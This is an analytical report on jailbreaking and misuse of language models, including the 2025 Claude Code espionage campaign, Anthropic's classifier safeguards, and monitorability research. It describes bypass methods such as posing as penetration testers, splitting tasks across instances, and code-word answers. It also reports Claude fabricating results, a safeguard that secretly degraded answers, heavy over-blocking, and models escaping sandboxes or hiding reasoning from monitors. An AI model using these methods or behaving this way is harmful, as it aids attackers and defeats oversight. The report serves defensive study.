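The attackers' methods were not very original. According to a language model that labeled their messages, 84.75% used flattery or tried to build rapport, 68.56% claimed an educational or research purpose, 65.67% described a hypothetical situation, and 44.42% used dense technical language. A message could use several of these strategies, most of which were already in the instructions. The study did not test which strategies worked.

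Hagendorff and colleagues describe the result as an inexpensive method that non-experts can use, which is true only once someone has written good instructions. Giving the attacking models just a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work. As with a universal jailbreak, most of the effort comes before the first use, and anyone who obtained a working set of instructions could reuse it without understanding it. The researchers have kept their full instructions private.

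An attacker who automates jailbreaking with a reasoning model doesn't need a high success rate. Suppose a skilled person holds 20 conversations a day and succeeds in 20% of them, while a program holds 2,000 and succeeds in 1%. The program gets 20 harmful answers a day and the person gets 4. However, 2,000 similar conversations are also easier for the target model's provider to notice. If the attacker uses a model hosted by another company to write the messages, that company can notice them too.

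*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks after giving them equal numbers of turns, retries and strategies. Some lost much of their advantage, so their published success rates had partly reflected how much searching they were allowed to do. Repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could also work about as well as more elaborate ways of inventing new ones. The biggest differences came from how an attack generated its messages, where a more capable language model would probably help.

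Later tests confirm that attack success depends heavily on the target model. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), all 100 single-turn attacks on DeepSeek-R1 failed, but attacks that spread a request over several turns succeeded 75.7% of the time, even with a monitor checking the conversation. For OLMo 3.1, another open model, the success rate rose from zero to only 5%.

GPT-5 did well against the automated attacker in *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026). The attack succeeded on 14% of requests when GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and none with medium. OpenAI's earlier experiments also found cases where a little reasoning left a model more vulnerable than almost none. The attack worked on most of the other reasoning models, so GPT-5's result with medium reasoning should not be taken as typical.

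### Using attackers to repair models

A model that can find weaknesses can also help a developer fix them. Hagendorff and colleagues tested a simple fix of their own by adding the same reminder to every message sent to the target. The reminder was an instruction to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for or built up to something harmful. When R1 attacked using ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a reply with the top harm score, and the average harm score was less than half of R1's in the main experiment. The researchers did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

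OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a much larger effort, using an internal model of the same name that attacks other models by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other at the same time, rewarding GPT-Red when an attack worked and the defenders when they resisted and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

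GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitates a model's chain of thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections work on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in needless refusals.

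GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker that later tested it, so one that attacks differently might do better than these impressive results suggest. Prompt injection is also easier to train against than jailbreaking, because the right behavior is usually clear: the model should do what the user asked and ignore the planted text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model may have no way to distinguish that user from an honest professional.

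OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks automatically, and spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) looking for universal ones in GPT-5.6. It plans to keep searching while the model is in use. Few attackers could afford this, and a company can attack its own model without having its account closed. It can then fix the weaknesses it finds in models it still controls. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot retrain copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies will keep their original safeguards while attackers improve every year.

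## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into other organizations' computer systems. Claude Code is a coding agent that lets Anthropic's model Claude run commands and use software tools. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

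Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the group used or whether the model reasoned before acting, so the case is better evidence about safety alignment in general than about chains of thought. But the campaign had real victims, whereas the jailbreak studies only scored a model's answers.

### What Claude did and what people did

A person chose each target. The group's software then had Claude map the target's systems, look for weaknesses, and write and test code to exploit them. Once a person approved, Claude broke in, collected passwords and other credentials, and used them to reach more systems. It also searched stolen data and sorted it by its value as intelligence.

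The human operators spent little time on the campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analyzing a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of its requests. At peak times Claude carried out several operations per second, which no person could do by hand.

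Despite the high share of automated operations in this estimate, people still decided when to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and what data to take. Automation itself was not new, since ordinary hacking software also performs thousands of operations without a person. Claude's role was new because it ran the tools, read the results and worked out what to try next, which used to take a skilled person. The group mostly used free, widely available security tools, and its own software mainly connected them to Claude.

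We cannot measure the capability gain from Anthropic's account because it does not include how long the same group would have taken with the same tools but without Claude.

Claude also sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which made each success less useful to them. The jailbreak may not have caused these errors, because models invent results for honest users too.

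### How the group got past Claude's refusals

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Companies hire people to attack their systems, a service known as penetration testing, which involves many of the same steps as a real attack. Claude had only the operators' word that they were doing this work, so it could not have detected a careful lie by reasoning better about its rules.

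The group also split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instances could not see the malicious purpose of the whole. This made the false story easier to believe. The full list of supposed clients included companies and government agencies in several countries, which might have raised suspicion, but an instance that only had to check whether a password worked would not have seen that list.

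Splitting the work only partly explains why Claude complied. Some tasks were suspicious even in isolation, such as sorting stolen data by intelligence value or creating a hidden account for later use. A penetration tester can usually prove that data is exposed without doing either. Anthropic wrote that Claude divided up the work and tracked campaigns over several days, so some instances probably saw more than one step. A model with better safety alignment might have refused at these points, even if it accepted the more routine tasks.

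### Detection, and doubts about the account

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organizations. It has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started work on detecting such campaigns earlier.

Anthropic did not say how long the campaign had been running before Anthropic noticed it. By then the group had broken into several organizations, and there was evidence that it had passed its access to other teams. Banning an intruder's Claude account doesn't remove the intruder from a victim's network.

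Critics objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that security companies usually share after an attack, such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. Other defenders use these traces to look for the same attackers in their own systems, and outsiders can use them to help check a report. Anthropic also did not name any victims or explain how it had linked the group to China.

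The company also had a commercial interest in the story, since it recommended AI for cyber defense and described how its own team had used Claude in the investigation. But a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably not have volunteered that Claude fabricated results. It seems reasonable to believe that a campaign of roughly this kind took place, though outsiders can't verify the 80% to 90% estimate or the attribution to China.

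### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) described the general problem in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, more than a year before the campaign. An attacker can break a harmful task into parts, then give the difficult but harmless parts to a strong, well-aligned model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model with poor safeguards.

The researchers tried this on four kinds of task: writing code with security flaws, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts and writing manipulative tweets. Combinations of models succeeded much more often than either model alone. Jones and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output.

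Such a model would have an attack success rate of zero, so this measure would miss the problem. More refusal training would do little to fix it, because honest people often need help with the same parts.

The argument works best when the difficult parts of a task are harmless. If the hardest step is openly harmful, the strong model can refuse it and the weak model may be unable to do it. Cybersecurity suits the attacker because defenders also need to find software flaws and test whether someone could exploit them.

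### Can monitoring see the whole?

A company does not have to judge each request separately. It can also look at everything an account does over days or weeks, and even weak signs of misuse can add up. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker's account as from an honest one. If each request counts as independent evidence, then after *n* of them

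odds that the account belongs to an attacker = (1 ÷ 999) × 2<sup>*n*</sup>

After one request, the probability that the user is an attacker is about 0.2%, which is far too low to justify a refusal. After ten requests it is about 51%, and after twenty it is 99.9%. A monitor that sees all twenty requests can therefore identify an attacker who could not be identified from any one of them.

However, real requests are not independent. A penetration tester, like an attacker, scans a network, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, so the company may learn little from a long series of such requests about whether the user has permission. It may have to ask for proof of who the user is and what they are allowed to test.

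Monitoring also depends on connecting an attacker's requests. If the attacker spreads the twenty requests evenly over ten accounts, the probability for each account is only 0.4%, and the company has to work out that the accounts belong together. The 2025 campaign involved several accounts, which Anthropic connected only after it had noticed the attack. It later said it was developing new techniques for investigating large operations spread across many accounts, which suggests that it did not consider the problem solved.

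Misuse is harder to detect when an attacker uses models from several companies, because each company sees only part of the work. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. Companies can share information about attackers, but none of them can monitor an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. Monitoring also requires companies to keep records of what their customers do, which reduces their customers' privacy.

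The campaign is evidence that monitoring can catch an attack split into parts when the attacker is fast and persistent. It is weaker evidence about slower attackers, since a company can only report the campaigns it finds. Malpedia, an online index of reports on malware and hacking groups, lists 37 of Anthropic's threat-group labels under the company's next major misuse report, from September 2026. Anthropic is evidently finding a lot of misuse, but this number could rise because detection has improved, misuse has increased, or both.

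### Attacks in late 2026

The group behind the 2025 campaign was well resourced and built its own software to direct Claude. A year later, attackers could download similar software. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about "agentic offensive frameworks," programs that use a language model to plan and carry out an attack. Developers originally made them to test defenses.

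Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said these attacks had become cheaper largely because of the frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Open-weight models and resold access help attackers avoid different safeguards. Attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so they do not need to split up the work or invent an innocent purpose. Resold access still comes with the company's safeguards, but the company may see only the reseller's account. If many people's requests pass through that account, the company will find it harder to tell what any one of them is doing.

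The NCSC also gave some reasons for reassurance. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the frameworks gave them no new kinds of ability. The attacks were noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The frameworks added speed, persistence and thoroughness at a low price, which increases the number of attempts more than the harm from each success. An organization with a forgotten password or an unprotected system may once have escaped notice for years, but an automated attacker can find these weaknesses within minutes.

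The rise in AI-assisted attacks was not obvious when it began. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. As late as November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered weaknesses. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements may measure slightly different things, but they suggest that a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that a newly released model is safe.

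In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI warned on December 5 of cyber campaigns around the world since at least October, whose targets included government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a Trump administration executive order requires the term. She also reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

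The FBI's main example was ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing framework. The agency also warned that attackers may label their network traffic as an authorized security scan to deceive whoever monitors the victim's network. The 2025 hackers told Claude much the same lie.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, adds that attackers were misusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July. The code-hosting site GitHub stopped offering it on October 8. A search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, and about 90% of them first appeared after the removal, which shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

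People still choose the targets and supervise these attacks, as they did in 2025. The FBI published about 100 internet addresses linked to the attacks, which other defenders can check for. These later cases make Anthropic's account more believable because they show that agents can do much of the work of an intrusion, but they do not confirm its estimate of how much Claude did.

### What a successful bypass could now yield

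The models available to attackers in 2025 were much weaker than today's. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The result therefore measures what an attacker might achieve after fully bypassing the safeguards, but not how difficult bypassing them would be.

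Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps and deliberately did not plan a way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

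Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, gives the time and cost of a typical success.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The models did original security research. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defenses, and built or repaired their own tools. This goes well beyond the 2025 campaign, in which Claude mostly operated existing tools and people had to check its findings.

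Several features made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Since today's automated attacks tend to be noisy, a good team might well notice one that lasts 15 hours. The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. As Zorz notes, the network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real organizations. But the models could do better with a larger budget or a human expert guiding them.

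*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, also reports a large increase in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, in tests using real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, "Elite."

An attacker might not be able to use all of this ability while hiding the purpose of the work. The models beat Zero Energy partly by combining what they learned from different systems over many hours. Some of that advantage may be lost if the attacker splits the task among instances without access to one another's work, though the attacker's own software could pass results between them. Claiming to be a penetration tester avoids this loss because the attacker can give the model the whole task. For the strongest models, a false purpose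 may therefore be more dangerous than splitting up the work, and checking who a user is may matter more than detecting suspicious fragments.

### How many attackers do refusals stop?

None of this evidence measures how often refusals deter attackers. Public reports describe attacks that happened, or that a company caught in progress. An attempt that someone abandons after a refusal is usually not reported publicly. Ten reported attacks could mean that 100 people tried to misuse a model and refusals stopped 90 of them, or that only 10 people tried and refusals stopped none.

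AI companies could learn more from their own records, for example by counting the accounts that stop making harmful requests after a refusal. Even then, they would not know whether the users had given up, opened other accounts or switched to an open-weight model. An attacker who switches to a weaker model might do less damage, so a refusal can reduce harm without preventing the attack.

The attackers' use of open models and resold access could mean that commercial safeguards are hindering them. But the NCSC also describes the open models as cheap and capable, which might be enough to explain why attackers choose them.

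## Claude Fable 5: classifiers placed around the model

Classifiers can block a harmful exchange even when the model was about to comply, so a company doesn't have to rely on its model's refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also gave a small group of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model and differed only in its safeguards.

### How Anthropic builds a classifier

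*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes these classifiers. The process starts with a "constitution," a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemistry, the rules allow explaining household chemicals but forbid helping to purify restricted ones. The list of allowed topics is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

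A language model with no refusal training then writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests. It then trains language models on the labeled examples until they can tell harmful examples from harmless ones. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and repeat the process.

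The original system had two classifiers. The input classifier processed the user's whole prompt and was trained to block attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer. After each token the model wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the full answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer once this estimate passed a threshold.

This improves on a filter like DeepSeek's, which sometimes withdrew R1's answers after the user had already seen them. But a classifier also depends on the software around it. During testing, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

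### The tests of 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

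Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the testers' prompts with different safeguards. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for the normal model. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Safety alignment made little difference, but this was a hard test for it because the testers had often reworded the questions until they no longer looked harmful.

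A second, more practical version covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a similar system for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, all in the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

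The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker might only learn by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated the most persistent users and fixed the weaknesses they found.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the first test had counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that building a weapon takes many steps, so partial help is worth much less. Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each. The chance of getting it for all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

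That calculation overstates the protection, because an attacker can try a different jailbreak on the steps that failed or find the missing information elsewhere. It also applies better to biology than to hacking, where someone who already has network access and needs one working exploit may not care whether the jailbreak works on anything else.

### A cheaper second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic had found in the original design by January 2026. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, which the output classifier could not interpret because it did not receive the prompt.

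Such attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

Their solution was an "exchange classifier," which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce the computation, they had a lightweight classifier check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The lightweight classifier can be allowed many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

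In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the model it guards:

harm score at token *t* = σ(*w* · *h*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*)

Here *h*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the activations at that token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The guarded model already computes *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, so the probe adds almost no computation.

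Each example used to train the probe has a single label for the whole exchange, so a conversation that turns harmful at the end is labeled harmful from its first word. Ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the harmless beginning too. To prevent this, the researchers gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word could not trigger it.

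The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
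| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions. The large drop in required compute matters because a company is more likely to run a safeguard on all its traffic if the safeguard needs little compute.

The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The robustness figure in the last row is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 queries. At the original system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models.

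Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the program found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether a universal jailbreak is found therefore depends on who looks and for how long.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model with much stronger abilities in cybersecurity and biology than its public predecessors. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to everyone else.

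Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distill the model. When one flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the service notified the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

Under this arrangement, an attacker whose request is flagged may still get an answer, subject to Opus 4.8's own safeguards, but it will be no better than one they could have got by choosing Opus 4.8 in the first place. Honest users flagged by mistake get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. Because these mistakes do less harm, Anthropic could flag more requests. At launch, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

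Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak. That is less time than the public spent breaking the 2025 system, though the two groups may have differed in skill. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

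Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on the data and to log each time an employee viewed it. The stored traffic could help Anthropic find attacks split into harmless-looking parts, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Security specialists call the combination of classifiers, refusals, access limits and monitoring defense in depth. Suppose a model complies with 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%. If their failures are independent, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that fools the classifier also fools the model, 5% get past both, and the model's refusals add no protection. A disguise that makes a request look innocent could easily fool both, so the true figure is probably between the two.

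One launch safeguard secretly made Fable 5's answers worse when users asked for help with training leading AI models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the backlash made Anthropic start openly handing these requests to Opus 4.8 within about a day. An attacker learns less from a bad answer than from a visible block, but honest users also can't tell whether a poor answer is the best the model can produce.

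### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold set by the company. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

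Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should always block prohibited uses such as ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. They block much low-risk work, such as finding software flaws that other models can already find, because it falls largely within the safety margin. They should allow ordinary tasks like debugging, but they block some of these by mistake.

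Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. The following example compares two classifier thresholds, assuming that 100 out of a million requests are harmful.

| Invented figures | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90% | 99% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
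| Harmless requests blocked (number) | 1,000 | 19,998 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 8.3% | 0.5% |

At the low threshold, the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests, but about 200 of every 201 requests it blocks are harmless, so a user who sees only the blocks might conclude that it is broken.

Lowering the threshold in this example stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones, roughly 2,100 for each harmful request stopped. Blocking that many harmless requests would be clearly unjustified for spam but might be justified for biological weapons, especially if blocked users still get an answer from a fairly capable model.

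The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. For example, if a disguise lowered a harmful request's score from 0.95 to 0.65, the request would get past a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.4. A less harmful request that starts at 0.5 would get past both with the same disguise, but the attacker would gain little from it.

This distinction explains a disagreement about Fable 5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had quickly bypassed the restriction meant to stop the model from creating cyberattacks. Anthropic replied at the end of June that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor, because they had unlocked requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the dangerous abilities it most wanted to block. Both can be right, since people did get past the classifiers, but that alone doesn't show how much an attacker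 gained. Anthropic has an interest in calling the jailbreaks minor, so independent measurements such as the AI Security Leaderboard's are useful.

### Narrowing the classifiers

The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 initially passed almost every question to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. Anthropic accepted such strict filters because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and because harmful and useful biology can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

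On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms and help with clinical tasks. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little.

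Moving the threshold alone would have let through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. Retraining can improve this trade-off because the classifier gets better at telling the two apart. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But it didn't publish how many such requests the old and new versions miss, so outsiders can see how much convenience users gained but can't tell whether safety declined.

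In cybersecurity, by contrast, a classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the later model's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session than before. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws in source code, which the earlier safeguards often blocked. The model is still not allowed to write exploits or do penetration testing.

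### Judging the user as well as the text

A classifier evaluates the text of a message, so it can't distinguish an attacker from a professional who sends the same message. A model that reasons about its rules has the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges this when it describes high-risk work, where the difference between legitimate and harmful use depends on who is doing the work and whether they have permission.

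With tiered access, Anthropic gets that missing information by checking who a customer is and what they do, and it gives approved customers looser safeguards. In the earlier example, 990 professionals and 10 attackers send the same message. If 900 of the professionals and one attacker pass the check, Anthropic can help them and refuse the other 90 professionals and nine attackers.

In this example, the check denies access to 90 professionals, while a spy might still get in by joining an approved organization or stealing one of its accounts. The check also gives Anthropic a lot of power over who can use the strongest models. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organizations had access to its less restricted version. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the original launch who argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific and technological progress.

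### What Fable 5.2 changed

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, kept the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, as with Fable 5.1. Security teams can now apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through a verification program that previously offered only weaker models. Life scientists have a similar program.

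The model behind the classifiers has become more capable, so a successful jailbreak could do more harm. On Anthropic's test of simulated cyberattacks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic still sends flagged requests to the much older Opus 4.8, possibly because a newer Opus model would help attackers too much. If so, the gap between what approved and unapproved users can do will widen with each release.

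Data retention has become less uniform. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers store their own records and automated monitoring runs where those records are stored. By default, the customer does any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. This protects their privacy but makes it harder for Anthropic to spot an attack spread over many of their requests.

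### When models stop writing down their steps

Companies often use another language model to monitor agents that work for hours. The monitor reads the agent's actions and, where possible, its chain of thought, which may reveal the purpose of actions that look innocent on their own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

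According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave certain content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

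In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

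These tests were about models escaping oversight, but people who misuse models could benefit from the same abilities. An attacker could tell an agent to keep the purpose of a task out of its reasoning, or give it work that it can plan without writing anything down.

Classifiers that read answers should lose less of their value, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs the model to write them out, and the classifier can read them too. Anthropic's probe might also keep working well, since a model has activations whether or not it writes down its steps. Cunningham and colleagues did not test it on problems solved silently, however. The loss is more serious when an agent carries out the attack itself, because its commands may look like ordinary security work and the written reasoning may have been the clearest sign of an attack.

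## The AI Security Leaderboard: what it costs to jailbreak a leading model

Companies mostly test their own safeguards, often by comparing a new model with the one before it, so customers can't use the results to judge whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than a competitor's model. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried the same attacks on leading models from four companies and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, but FAR.AI could jailbreak xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

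Testing the models without jailbreaks would hardly have revealed this difference. In the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues first sent each model 360 harmful requests, ten times each, without a jailbreak. They counted a request as answered if any of the ten tries worked. Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, so every model refused more than 95% of the requests.

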